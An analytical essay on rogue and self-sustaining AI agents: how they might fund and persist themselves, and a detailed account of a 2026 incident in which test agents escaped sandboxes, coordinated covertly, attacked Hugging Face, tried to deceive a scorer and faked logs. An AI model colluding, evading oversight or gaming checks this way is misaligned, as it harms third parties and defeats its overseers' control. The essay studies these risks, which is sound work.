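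They also argue that evolving AI could become dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence. Rabies is a simple virus, yet it has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. An AI system that replicated efficiently could likewise harm people without outthinking them, by exploiting a weakness or using up resources they need. The argument is convincing for localised harm, since the Morris worm caused plenty without any intelligence. A threat to society as a whole would require much more, because agents run out of easy hosts and would then have to take resources that people were defending.

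In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that it must therefore produce selfish systems. Domestic animals also evolve, and people have bred many of them to be docile. The difference depends on who controls reproduction, a point Boudry also makes in an essay for Human Progress, where he says that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard. An AI that could reproduce without human supervision would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree that feral superintelligent AI could be a grave danger.

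Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think comparing AI systems with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. People want agents that get past obstacles, and an agent could treat an administrator's attempt to block it as an obstacle to get past.

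They also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and his co-authors say that so many people copy, modify and choose among these models for different reasons that the process starts to resemble an ecosystem. Boudry says it still resembles breeding, because thousands of people bred dogs without central direction, and their different preferences produced many kinds of dog. To him, someone who selects an AI for its hacking ability is also a breeder with bad intentions.

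Boudry's distinction helps explain where a dangerous trait came from, but it matters less once copies are spreading. A virus-like agent is feral by Boudry's standard as soon as it copies itself without supervision, even if a criminal bred its ancestors. The freelance agents in the forum essay are more like house cats, because customers influence which ones prosper but each agent decides when to copy itself.

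An agent that goes feral would at least start with traits people had selected. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs do not turn back into wolves. They still wag their tails, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, though many still do. A model's training to refuse harmful requests might similarly limit its spread, unless an attacker removed that training first.

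Researchers disagree about how close all this is. Boudry thinks current AI techniques are still domestication. He discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents rewrite themselves. People set the tests that largely determine which versions reproduce, and none of the agents reproduce in the wild. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by breaking into machines, citing the Fudan and Palisade experiments.

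This overstates the evidence. The unprompted copying at Fudan happened only in a scenario designed to encourage it, and Palisade's agents were following instructions. The experiments do support the narrower claim that agents now have much of the ability they would need to reproduce outside human control.

Müller and his co-authors also argue for precaution, because behavioural tests can miss rare failures and society shouldn't wait for certainty when the worst outcome could be its collapse. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, because any imperfect control will favour systems that can evade it. Complete control is very hard to achieve when anyone can download the weights of capable models.

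Boudry agrees that efforts to remove feral AI would select for systems that are harder to remove. He expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Defenders would have well-behaved AI systems to help them, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The malware record is encouraging but may be a weak guide, because most computer viruses, by Boudry and Friederich's own account, have no source of variation. Defenders have mainly had to keep up with human programmers, and have much less experience with software that can change its methods and pass the changes on.

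## Agents that pay for their own operation

To run without a sponsor, a utility-like agent needs an income, a way to hold money without a bank account, and sellers that will do business with software.

### What an agent has to earn

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent, which differ in who pays the agent's bills and what can still stop it.

| Level | Who pays | What can still stop the agent |
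|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | A sponsor | The sponsor, by ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | The agent, from its earnings | The company that hosts it, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replicating | The agent, which also buys machines for its copies | Defenders who remove copies faster than new ones appear, or a change in the market that ends its income |
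| 4. Fully self-sovereign | The agent, which also revises how it earns | No single party, if the agent adapts as well as Qu and colleagues suppose |

To reach Level 2, an agent has to meet a break-even condition. Over a chosen period, such as a week, it has to expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference means running the model, which an agent can pay for by the token or by the hour. Tools are outside services that charge for use, cloud covers the server and storage, and transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. Retries, the money an agent spends on failed attempts, are probably the hardest cost to predict, because a client pays once for a finished job however many attempts it took.

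Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn user named Benavides, who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also cite MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, which puts the running cost of its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that price, running the model all week would cost about $168, leaving an agent that earned $200 with about $32 for all its other costs.

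This is weak evidence. Both figures are self-reported, and they come from different systems, so they don't show that a model as cheap as M2.5 could have earned the $200.

An average surplus may not be enough either, because an agent has to pay its bills even in a week with no income. With a surplus of $32 a week, it would need more than five weeks to save the $168 that one such week costs. But it doesn't have to run all the time. If it could do the same work in 40 hours and then shut down until the next week, it would pay $40 instead of $168. Qu and colleagues make a similar point to people who think self-funding is too difficult, arguing that an agent only has to be profitable at some narrow kind of work, or some of the time.

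### Holding money and buying compute

An agent can't open a bank account in its own name, because banks open accounts only for people and companies. It can use a cryptocurrency wallet instead, which requires only a secret number called a private key. Any person or program that has the key can sign payments, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature. Nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain itself, but the companies behind some coins can freeze them. This is especially true of stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep their value close to that of a dollar or another currency. If an agent avoids stablecoins for this reason, its savings may lose a lot of value in a week.

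The idea of software that keeps its own earnings is older than today's agents. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami ran such a system in 2022, hoping to create artificial agents that live for themselves and not as tools for people (*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, 2024). They used an Ethereum test network, where the coins have no value, so they tested the mechanism but not whether anyone would pay real money for what it did.

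If a person set up the agent's wallet, that person could have kept a copy of the private key. To prevent this, some developers run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's operator can't read what is inside. The agent generates its private key there, so no person ever sees it. The hardware can also produce a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, so a stranger can check that nobody has replaced the agent with something else. Intel, AMD and ARM all make versions of these environments, and Nvidia has added one to its recent AI processors.

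*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that had its own Ethereum wallet and X account. Sealed Intel hardware generated the credentials for both and kept them from the developers, so the developers could not act as the agent while it ran. The design included a timed release so the credentials could be recovered later.

Sealed hardware protects an agent's secrets, but the operator can still unplug the machine. Someone may also keep the right to change the agent's program. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people who had worked on agents of this kind. One developer, whose agent registered accounts and posted on Twitter by itself, said he couldn't get into its email. But his company's key management system lets customers decide who may approve updates, and they can choose a single person. An agent set up this way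 is not very independent, because that person can rewrite it even without being able to see its passwords.

The agent also has to buy compute. Several networks now pay people in cryptocurrency for letting others use their processors. One of them, io.net, combines processors from many owners into clusters for running AI models, while Phala Network offers machines with sealed hardware. Hu and Long (2026) conclude in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that an agent can already buy its own inference, citing Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency and requires no account.

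That seems right for open-weight models, but the industry often overstates how decentralised its products are. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur, who found that most AI token projects offered an "illusion of decentralized AI". People used the tokens mainly for speculation, and most of the computation took place on ordinary machines. A manager whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that agents' models and the logic that connects them are not on a blockchain, and that agents deal with people through centralised platforms. An agent can therefore have a wallet that nobody can close and still depend on several companies to use the money in it.

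### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Andy Ayrey, an artist who works with AI, launched the chatbot Truth Terminal in June 2024 as performance art. It posted absurd and provocative messages on its own Twitter account and had its own cryptocurrency wallet. Hu and colleagues write that it asked for funding unprompted and got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans then created GOAT, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency people buy for the joke or in the hope that its price will rise. GOAT's valuation peaked at $1 billion that December, and Truth Terminal came to control tokens worth millions of dollars.

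Truth Terminal became rich through one wealthy man's generosity and people betting on a joke, not by running a business. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that crypto enthusiasts treat the money they put into such an agent as a game token and don't much care if they lose it. Truth Terminal also needed its Twitter account to keep these enthusiasts' attention, and Twitter could have closed the account at any time.

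As the sums grew, Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the assets, with a board of trustees to guide the agent. If he could hand the assets to a trust, he presumably had some control over them, which doesn't fit well with descriptions of Truth Terminal as free from human control. In October 2025, a BBC headline described the agent as fighting to become a person. Its status in late 2026 is unclear.

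Spore.fun, which opened in 2024, tried to support a whole population of agents with the same source of income. Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed it, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Its agents run on Phala's sealed hardware and have their own wallets and social media accounts. Each agent starts by issuing a token through Pump.fun, a service on the Solana blockchain, and survives if people want to trade the token. When the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can produce two "children". Holders of the parent's token vote on what the children will be like.

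The $500,000 greatly overstates what the agent could spend. It is a fully diluted valuation, which multiplies the latest price of one token by the number that will ever exist. If there are a billion tokens and somebody has just paid a twentieth of a cent for one, the valuation is $500,000, even if the agent has only a few hundred dollars to spend. The agent also couldn't sell a large share of its tokens without pushing the price down. Hu and colleagues give a total value of $10 billion for tokens linked to such agents in December 2024, but the agents likewise couldn't have spent that amount on servers.

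*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that Spore.fun was still running agents in 2026. It cites an earlier study of the system, in which agents survived or died out under real market pressure, exploited quirks in the platforms they used, and came to behave differently from their ancestors. Spore.fun is the closest thing so far to a population of self-funding agents, but it depends on Phala for machines, Pump.fun for issuing tokens, social media companies for publicity, and human voters for the design of each new generation. Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most have a single source of income, usually memecoins, and a change in one platform's rules could cut it off.

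### Whether agents can earn a living

Selling useful work would be a steadier source of income than selling tokens. The best-known measure of how well agents can do such work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), a test made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, including logos, reports, animations, data analysis and architectural drawings. Human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

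The best agent at the launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues use this figure, but it is now badly out of date. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reproduces the ranking of 10 November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

A success rate is a poor measure of profit, because the agent pays for every attempt and earns nothing from the failures. The median project in the index is worth $200. If the chance of success is the same at every price, the average income from attempting a $200 project has risen as follows.

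| Date | Best agent | Projects with acceptable work | Average income per attempt at a $200 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $83 |

The original test allowed up to $30 of computing per attempt, so an agent like Manus could have lost money on nearly everything it tried. The researchers raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If Fable 5.2 spent that much on each attempt at a typical $200 project, it would earn an average of $83 per attempt and lose $67. It may well need less computing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the agent could use about two million per attempt before losing money, ignoring the cheaper input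 tokens.

Larger projects look more promising. The average project is worth about $600, three times the median, because a few are very expensive. In July the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so the expensive ones may not be harder for them. At a 41.3% success rate, an agent would earn an average of $248 per attempt at a $600 project, well over $150. On these figures, a leading agent could now pay for its own computing if somebody gave it a steady supply of well-paid projects.

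Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which the company runs with the Center for AI Safety, leaves out any project that requires direct contact with a client. The agents receive a complete brief with all the files, and they don't have to find the client, persuade anyone to hire them, ask what an unclear instruction means or get the client to pay. Scale Labs also publishes a measure called "dollars earned", but it adds up the prices of the accepted projects without subtracting what they cost to produce.

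*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the related objection that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job. More recent evidence supports this objection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and five other models tried real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

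Agents are also bad at telling whether their work is good enough, which matters more when no person checks it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model, and it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts had approved only 6.25%. The Center also found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. An agent working alone would therefore send clients a lot of bad work and soon get bad ratings. Adding a separate critic agent improved the results, but running the critic also costs money.

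Some agents can now at least prepare a business. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues and wrote a marketing plan with prices. The $20,000 target is about $385 a week, more than twice the $168 in the earlier example. But the hard part of such a business is getting people to subscribe, and a marketing plan doesn't show that anyone will.

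*AI Agent Economics* (2026) puts agents in a simulated world where they need energy to keep running. The agents were not told to trade, but they produced things of value, exchanged resources and temporarily supported each other. This suggests that agents may start producing and trading when their survival depends on it, but a simulation can't show whether human customers would pay them.

### Competition from agents that companies run

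If an ownerless agent finds profitable work, companies will run the same model to do the same work, and competition between them will push the price down towards their costs. Their demand may also raise the price of compute. The ownerless agent has the same basic costs as the companies' agents, plus others. It may pay more for compute from sellers that don't ask who is buying, and it may also pay for sealed hardware and cryptocurrency fees. It has to replace accounts that platforms close, and it can't sign an ordinary contract or reassure clients who want someone they can sue. Once the price has fallen to the companies' costs, the agent loses money on every job.

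Companies have overheads that an ownerless agent avoids, such as managers' salaries and profits for shareholders, but they can spread these over many agents. If a manager who costs $100,000 a year looks after a thousand agents, that adds only about one cent per agent per hour. If the ownerless agent's extra costs are fifteen cents an hour, it would lose fourteen cents an hour, or nearly $24 a week. These figures are only illustrative, but the saving from avoiding company overheads looks small.

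A study of Upwork gives some support to the idea that AI makes clients more sensitive to price. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers and more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after the release of ChatGPT. In that work, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their asking hourly rate became more useful. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers.

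Clients who care less about a worker's background are more likely to hire an ownerless agent, which has no education or career. But the agent would have to win the work on price, where a company's agents have the advantage. The study is only an indirect test, because it covers human freelancers competing in a market that AI has changed, not agents competing with one another.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects, which seems to suggest the opposite. But these projects also involved more hours, so larger budgets don't necessarily mean higher hourly rates. Many of these clients may want a person who is good at using AI, which an ownerless agent can't offer. Both companies also have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers.

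The argument is strongest for work that many agents can do equally well, such as simple logos or product descriptions, and weaker for new services. The first agent to sell news about park projects might earn good money for months before anyone copied it, and an agent that kept finding such openings could survive for a long time. Dean Ball, who expects online odd jobs to pay agents only a subsistence income, writes in Hyperdimensional that he doesn't know how many self-sovereign agents the market could support. They could remain rare if there is too little profit in such work.

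When prices do fall to the companies' costs, an ownerless agent has three ways to survive. It can pay less than the companies do for its resources, live on donations, or do work that companies refuse. Some of this work is criminal, and Ball gives the example of agents searching public data for evidence of secret affairs to use against people. Some is legal but would embarrass a company or upset its bank. For example, an agent that republished censored news might have many grateful readers without facing competition from companies.

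Utility-like agents could become more virus-like as they look for cheaper resources. Companies can make most of the same legal savings as agents, such as running only when compute is cheap, but they can't openly run their business on hijacked machines. An agent that spends $168 a week and earns $150 could close the gap by moving about 11% of its computing onto machines it had broken into. It might then save more by installing whole copies of itself there, which would make it partly virus-like. If many agents are struggling to pay their bills, those that steal computing will outlast the rest.

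Competition could also keep agents of both kinds rare. If companies' agents do nearly all the profitable work, ownerless agents will have less money to pay for their operation, and those that can't or won't steal would stop running. The companies' agents might still replicate and adapt, but someone would be in charge of them and could shut them down.

### Users who depend on an agent

An agent that can't compete on price may still survive if people have come to depend on it. Some of them will pay for it, run it on their own machines or object when somebody tries to shut it down. By contrast, people who find a worm on their computer want it gone, so defenders can count on their help.

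If a thousand people relied on an agent that cost $168 a week, they could keep it running by donating only 17 cents each a week. They might also keep paying above the market price, because switching would mean moving their records, learning a new system and losing whatever the agent knew about them. The competition argument assumes that customers will leave for a cheaper supplier, but dependent customers often stay.

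Some organisations already want agents because people are unreliable. Hu and colleagues interviewed the creator of a blockchain social app, who praised agents that carry out an organisation's rules: "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy." Members of such an organisation may let an agent approve grants, pay suppliers and manage their shared savings. After a few years, perhaps none of them would know how to do these things without it. Switching it off could leave bills unpaid and money out of reach, so even members who distrusted it would have a reason to delay.

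Owning an agent's token makes people depend on the agent in a more selfish way. If Truth Terminal had stopped posting, the GOAT token would probably have lost much of its value, so thousands of strangers had a financial interest in keeping the agent going, even if they didn't find it useful or like it.

People may also defend an agent out of affection or principle. Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals, which the law treats differently by species. The United States protects wild mustangs as part of its heritage, while authorities kill feral pigs as pests. Hu and Fangting expect some agents to attract people who see them as digital wildlife and want to leave them alone.

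This support lasts only until users switch to a better service. But an authority that wants to remove a popular agent has to deal with its users as well as its software. Ball hopes for a benign version, in which agents do useful work almost for free because it keeps them running, much as plants produce oxygen in the course of living. Users would enjoy this, but would also find the agents harder to give up.

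### Agents that outlive their principals

An agent that pays its own bills won't necessarily stop when its principal disappears. Hu and Fangting describe three ways this can happen: a person may die, a person may lose the keys that control the agent, or the members of an organisation may gradually stop taking part. In each case, the agent continues with its last instructions, as a trading agent does after its owner has died.

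Hu and Fangting argue that such an agent can go bankrupt but can't die. It freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later. This is true of a smart contract, which stays on the blockchain for as long as the blockchain runs. It is less convincing for an agent that uses a language model, because the model, the harness and the agent's memory are usually on rented machines, and the hosting company will eventually delete the files if it doesn't receive its rent. Someone could revive the agent after many years only if it had paid for storage in advance or left copies with someone, and if the keys locked in its sealed hardware had also survived.

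An agent that doesn't run out of money may still drift from its original purpose. Over the years, companies will withdraw the model it uses, and it will have to switch to others that may interpret its instructions differently. Its memory will also fill up with material it comes across online. With nobody to correct it, Hu and Fangting expect it to keep the habits that bring in money and lose the others, until its original purpose no longer describes what it does. Spore.fun's agents developed different ideologies just from exposure to social media. Nobody has run an agent for decades, so we don't know how far one would drift in that time.

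Hu and Long have designed a protocol in which a person writes a will for an agent to carry out. After witnesses confirm the person's death, the agent starts up with money and memories the person left to it. It could look after an archive, give to charity or continue an unfinished project. Relatives and courts could not overrule it, and only a procedure the person had agreed to beforehand could end it. The project is speculative design. Visitors to its website can draft a will and test it in a simulation, but Hu and Long have not activated any agents.

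The protocol lets the agent spend no more than the return on its endowment, so that the capital lasts. At $1 an hour, running constantly costs $8,760 a year, which would require an endowment of $219,000 at a 4% return. An agent that ran for an hour a day would need only about $9,000. Many people with savings could therefore afford to run a modest agent indefinitely, provided that the investments keep earning that return and computing doesn't become more expensive.

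Relatives can also add money, and their dependence on the agent can keep them paying. One participant from a family that honours its ancestors asked for an agent that would bless the grandchildren each year at Qingming, the Chinese festival for tending graves. The grandchildren would send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on its own upkeep. Hu and Long observe that the ancestors who received the most offerings would last longest. Grandchildren who stopped paying would be letting a grandparent's voice go silent, and few commercial services give customers such a strong reason to keep paying.

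Hu and Fangting also wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, to prevent ownerless agents. It would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir didn't come forward, a community would vote on who should take over. They then describe ways to defeat the standard. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or conceal a real death and keep the agent's earnings. An agent with enough money could hire people to pass the identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist, then name its own wallet as the heir so that it would in effect own itself.

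## What unauthorised agents have done outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations while developers were testing the agents. The largest and best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were clearly rogue, since OpenAI had authorised none of this. Whether they were also virus-like or utility-like depends on where they ran, what they left behind and what stopped them.

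### How the agents came to work together

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

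Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, so agents with impossible tasks kept looking for another way to pass.

The sandboxes shared only an internal store from which agents could download software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet.

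In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. By 8 July agents were leaving messages again, using a different method. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating this way. The tendency to leave messages was therefore already in the model's weights, and erasing the board did not remove it.

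OpenAI had just launched tens of thousands of agents. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

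### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for useful material about the test. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it wrote that they had been seeking test solutions. METR's investigators, who read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation is more convincing, since the agents could already calculate the flags.

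On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins publicly visible online and posted them on the board. The next morning it got a Hugging Face server to return confidential data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

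Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents, and many were inclined to help agents they regarded as peers.

The agents also used resources belonging to other people. They took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet. They stored stolen data and attack files in a stranger's account at another company, using a login that someone had exposed online. Both helped the attack, but neither ran the agents' model.

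### How people noticed and stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was going on before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
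| 5 July | Staff investigating the crash found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity around OpenAI's store | OpenAI began stopping the test |
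| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies linked OpenAI's findings to the break-in on 20 July, when some of the logins OpenAI had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

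Much of the attack had ended before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously, and by early that day all eleven of the most important coordinators were gone. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was. The event that slowed the attack most may therefore not have been a response to anyone noticing it.

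### How far the agents meet the definitions

The agents were not virus-like, because they didn't put working copies of themselves on the machines they broke into. On Hugging Face's servers they installed a small control program that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The program contained no model and could do nothing without commands, though one could call it part of the agents' harness. Dean Ball pointed out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model, which it could not have done if the agents had installed the model elsewhere.

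The agents were not utility-like either, because OpenAI supplied their compute, each had a limited budget, and they did not try to earn money or find somewhere else to run. By the tests of persistence described earlier, they would have stopped soon after OpenAI withdrew its support, no matter how many of Hugging Face's servers they controlled.

Their work did outlast individual agents, though. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so it could take over the research. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

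The work also passed between models. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. None of these agents had replicated. The project continued because OpenAI kept launching new agents where they could find what earlier ones had left.

This makes the incident more like the spread of self-copying instructions than of a worm. Emptying the store would have interrupted the spread for a while, as it did on 6 July. Stopping individual agents would have achieved less, because their successors could pick up the notes.

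The agents also showed surprisingly little interest in their own survival. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others, and several crashed or ended their runs as a result. Certain agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks. In another case, two agents prepared for the possibility of stopping instead of trying to prevent it. Each agreed to run a process that would restore the other's altered files, so that the files would remain if one agent stopped.

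The details call for some caution. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse the material, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information. But METR believes the transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and Hugging Face independently confirmed the break-in, so the main events are not in much doubt.

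It is harder to say how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack outside systems during ExploitGym, and reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness from its products. The company describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated them. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave quite a few incidents if companies run millions of agents.

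### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of the company's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The package did not necessarily put a working copy of Claude on each system, though the incident may sound more like a worm than anything the OpenAI agents did.

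The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests, which included 122 runs on the live internet. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If so, the behaviour is not limited to one OpenAI research model, and developers should expect it wherever many agents can write to a shared service.

Unauthorised access alone is weak evidence that an agent can persist. An agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which is serious because of the records such a system may hold. But an agent that can read or change records may still stop as soon as its operator closes its account.

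The Chinese agent ROME is more relevant to persistence, because it reportedly diverted compute to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, describes a training system in which the agent works inside sandboxes while a separate program uses the results to improve the model. Mining could in principle turn compute into money, which a utility-like agent needs. But to fund itself, ROME would also have had to keep the coins in a wallet it controlled and spend them on machines outside its developers' reach, since they could stop it by turning off their own processors.

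### Whether anyone would notice a successful case

These incidents show that agents can act without authorisation across the systems of several organisations, but not that a population of agents can keep itself going. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed, and at the end of that month Bonifacic still described self-replicating AI as something Anthropic expected soon. No later public report appears to describe an agent that has copied or sustained itself in the wild. Even Spore.fun, which has come closest, depends on people's votes.

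One could reply that we hear only about agents that somebody caught. An agent that survived would probably also be good at avoiding attention, so the public record would consist mostly of failures.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports this reply. OpenAI staff saw signs of the message board in May but did not understand the scale of the problem until July, although everything was running on the company's own machines. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had faked records so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the fakes METR found were small and obvious, but better ones might have escaped notice. OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it wanted to switch off. It reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models by 23 July, then found another version and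 shut it down on 29 July.

But hiding becomes harder as a population grows. The OpenAI agents sent so many requests that they crashed the store, which led staff to the unauthorised account. A large virus-like population would also need expensive processors, which owners tend to watch. The lack of any reported case is therefore fairly good evidence that no such population is spreading widely.

It is much weaker evidence about utility-like agents. An agent that pays its bills and does ordinary work gives nobody a reason to complain, and its hosting company might see it as just another customer. A few such agents could already be running without anyone knowing that their owners had left.

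Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a self-sustaining group of agents started six months ago. If people had a 30% chance each month of noticing such a group, six months without a report should lower that estimate to about 1.3%. If the monthly chance were only 2%, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a lack of reports is stronger evidence against a noisy worm than against a quiet trading program.

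A group of agents inside an AI company might be the hardest to detect. They would not have to steal weights or find suitable hardware, because the company already has both. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in the company's cloud. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts and six running software environments that agents had created. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the agents used this access to run a model in secret. But an agent that did so could keep running at the company's expense for as long as its computing use looked like normal research.

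## Who can stop an agent that runs across many systems

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it owned their model, controlled their machines and paid for everything they used. Another agent might get its model from one company, its machines from several more and its money from customers in many countries. To stop it, somebody has to find a control point, meaning a party or component whose withdrawal would make the agent stop.

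Courts and regulators usually deal with a harmful system by finding the person behind it, the principal, and ordering that person to change it. Hu and Rong describe two ways this can fail. The authorities may be unable to find anyone responsible, which is the accountability gap. Or they may know who is responsible, but that person can't change or stop the system, which is the incapacitation gap. Either gap can occur without the other. If an anonymous person runs an agent on a rented server, nobody knows whom to hold responsible, but the hosting company can still switch the agent off.

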